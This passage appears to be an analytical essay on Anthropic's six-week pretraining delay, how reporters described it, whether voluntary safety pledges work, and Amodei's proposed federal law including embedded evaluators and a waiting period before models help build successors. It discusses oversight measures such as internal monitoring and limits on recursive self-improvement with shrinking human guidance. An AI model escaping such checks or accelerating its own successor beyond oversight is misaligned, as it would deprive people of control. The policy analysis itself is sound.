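Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed giving outside evaluators lasting access. It also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Anthropic acted immediately only on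 the proposal for evaluator access.

The second essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It announced a six-week delay, but journalists disagreed about what was delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a pause in the release of a model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to release, but reports that the company had pushed back training. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January.

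The confusion is understandable, because the essay describes two other delays as well.

| What Anthropic held back | Its reason | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) | In January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| General release of some new models | The filters against misuse were below the standard it wanted | When the filters improve |
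| Full use of one model inside the company | To finish tests and strengthen monitoring | After that work |

Managers chose to delay pretraining. Amodei writes that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met. The delay therefore followed from a new standard, not from a model crossing a threshold set in 2023 or even in February 2026. He adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The decision on general release also rested on the company's beliefs about what more capable models require.

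Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in an October stock-market filing. The company said it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect the model from theft, and warned that such pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors.

It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar objection, since no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore makes the reported delay more credible, but it does not oblige Anthropic to wait until its safeguards are good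 enough.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The loss is smaller in Gan's race model. If each month of head start changes the odds as Gan assumes, losing six weeks would reduce a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33 to about 31 percent in a race between three evenly matched laboratories. Gan's assumption about how much speed matters is a guess, and the same delay would hurt a laboratory much more if the first company to finish took everything.

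The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise is poor evidence that markets reward caution, because the October filing had already disclosed the delay, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

### Did the promise make a difference?

A threshold can be useful without causing a pause if it gets safeguards built in time. Anthropic never had to pause alone while its pledge was in force, and it delayed several models after withdrawing the pledge, but this doesn't show that the pledge was useless. If Karnofsky is right, the old threshold's main benefit was getting the filters built before Claude Opus 4 needed them, which made a pause unnecessary.

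The opposite reading, that judgement works as well as a promise, is also open to doubt. The models of late 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023, so any cautious company had more reason to delay. Anthropic was also under pressure. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, as The Next Web recounts. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and voters had just elected a House of Representatives whose new majority wanted to regulate AI. METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Any of these might have led to a delay with little help from the managers' own judgement, and a company that slows down under public pressure may speed up again when the pressure passes.

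Karnofsky thought that Anthropic might have had to stop for years if a model had reached ASL-4 under the 2023 rules. Under its own judgement, Anthropic stopped for six weeks. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its next model would have reached ASL-4. But it shows how far the company's preferred delay could fall short of one it had once promised. Whether society gained or lost from the shorter delay depends on what rivals would have done during those years.

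There is little independent evidence to settle such points. Anthropic describes on its transparency pages how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, and it grades its own progress on its goals. In April 2026, for instance, it reported that it had launched its planned security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A project's launch is easy to verify but is little evidence that the models are safer. Obsolete compared the ASL-4 promise with what Anthropic later published, which was a better test of compliance because someone other than the company chose which promise to check.

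### Asking for the same rule for everyone

In his November essay, Amodei also outlines a federal law with five elements. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

| Element | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models | Publishes Risk Reports |
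| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block unsafe models | Tests its models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent experts | Has admitted METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help to build its successor | Is trying a 14-day wait |
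| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond certain capabilities without matching safety, or a limit on computing power for AI research | Delayed pretraining by six weeks |

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one with less and less human guidance. The shorter the cycle from one generation to the next, the larger the proportional delay from a fixed wait. A 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month cycle by about half and make a one-month cycle four times as long. Anthropic's 14-day version would add about 8 percent to the slower cycle and nearly half to the faster one.

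In Anthropic's trial, the wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so alignment and security researchers can use the new model immediately. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that the essay doesn't say who will check. The same research could easily improve both safety and capabilities. A company could also rush the stage before the wait to make up the time, as in Qi's model of release dates.

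The fifth element resembles the 2023 pledge applied to every developer. A developer would have to stop at a stated capability until its safety measures caught up, but a federal body could decide when a pause was warranted. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting computing power but prefers this approach because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. His position fits a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits one that wants to look responsible while waiting for a law that may never pass. Support for a specific bill with a heavy penalty would help distinguish the two explanations.

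Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. Some of his critics want much stricter limits, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

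Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that they would be effectively enforced. He believes companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also points out that Anthropic's compliance framework for California's SB 53 is separate from its scaling policy. Anthropic confirms in version 3.0 of the policy that it handles such legal requirements in separate documents. A developer could therefore keep its more demanding promises in a document that might not be enforceable under the California law. A federal threshold would avoid this only if the government, rather than the developer, specified the capability, the test and the consequence.
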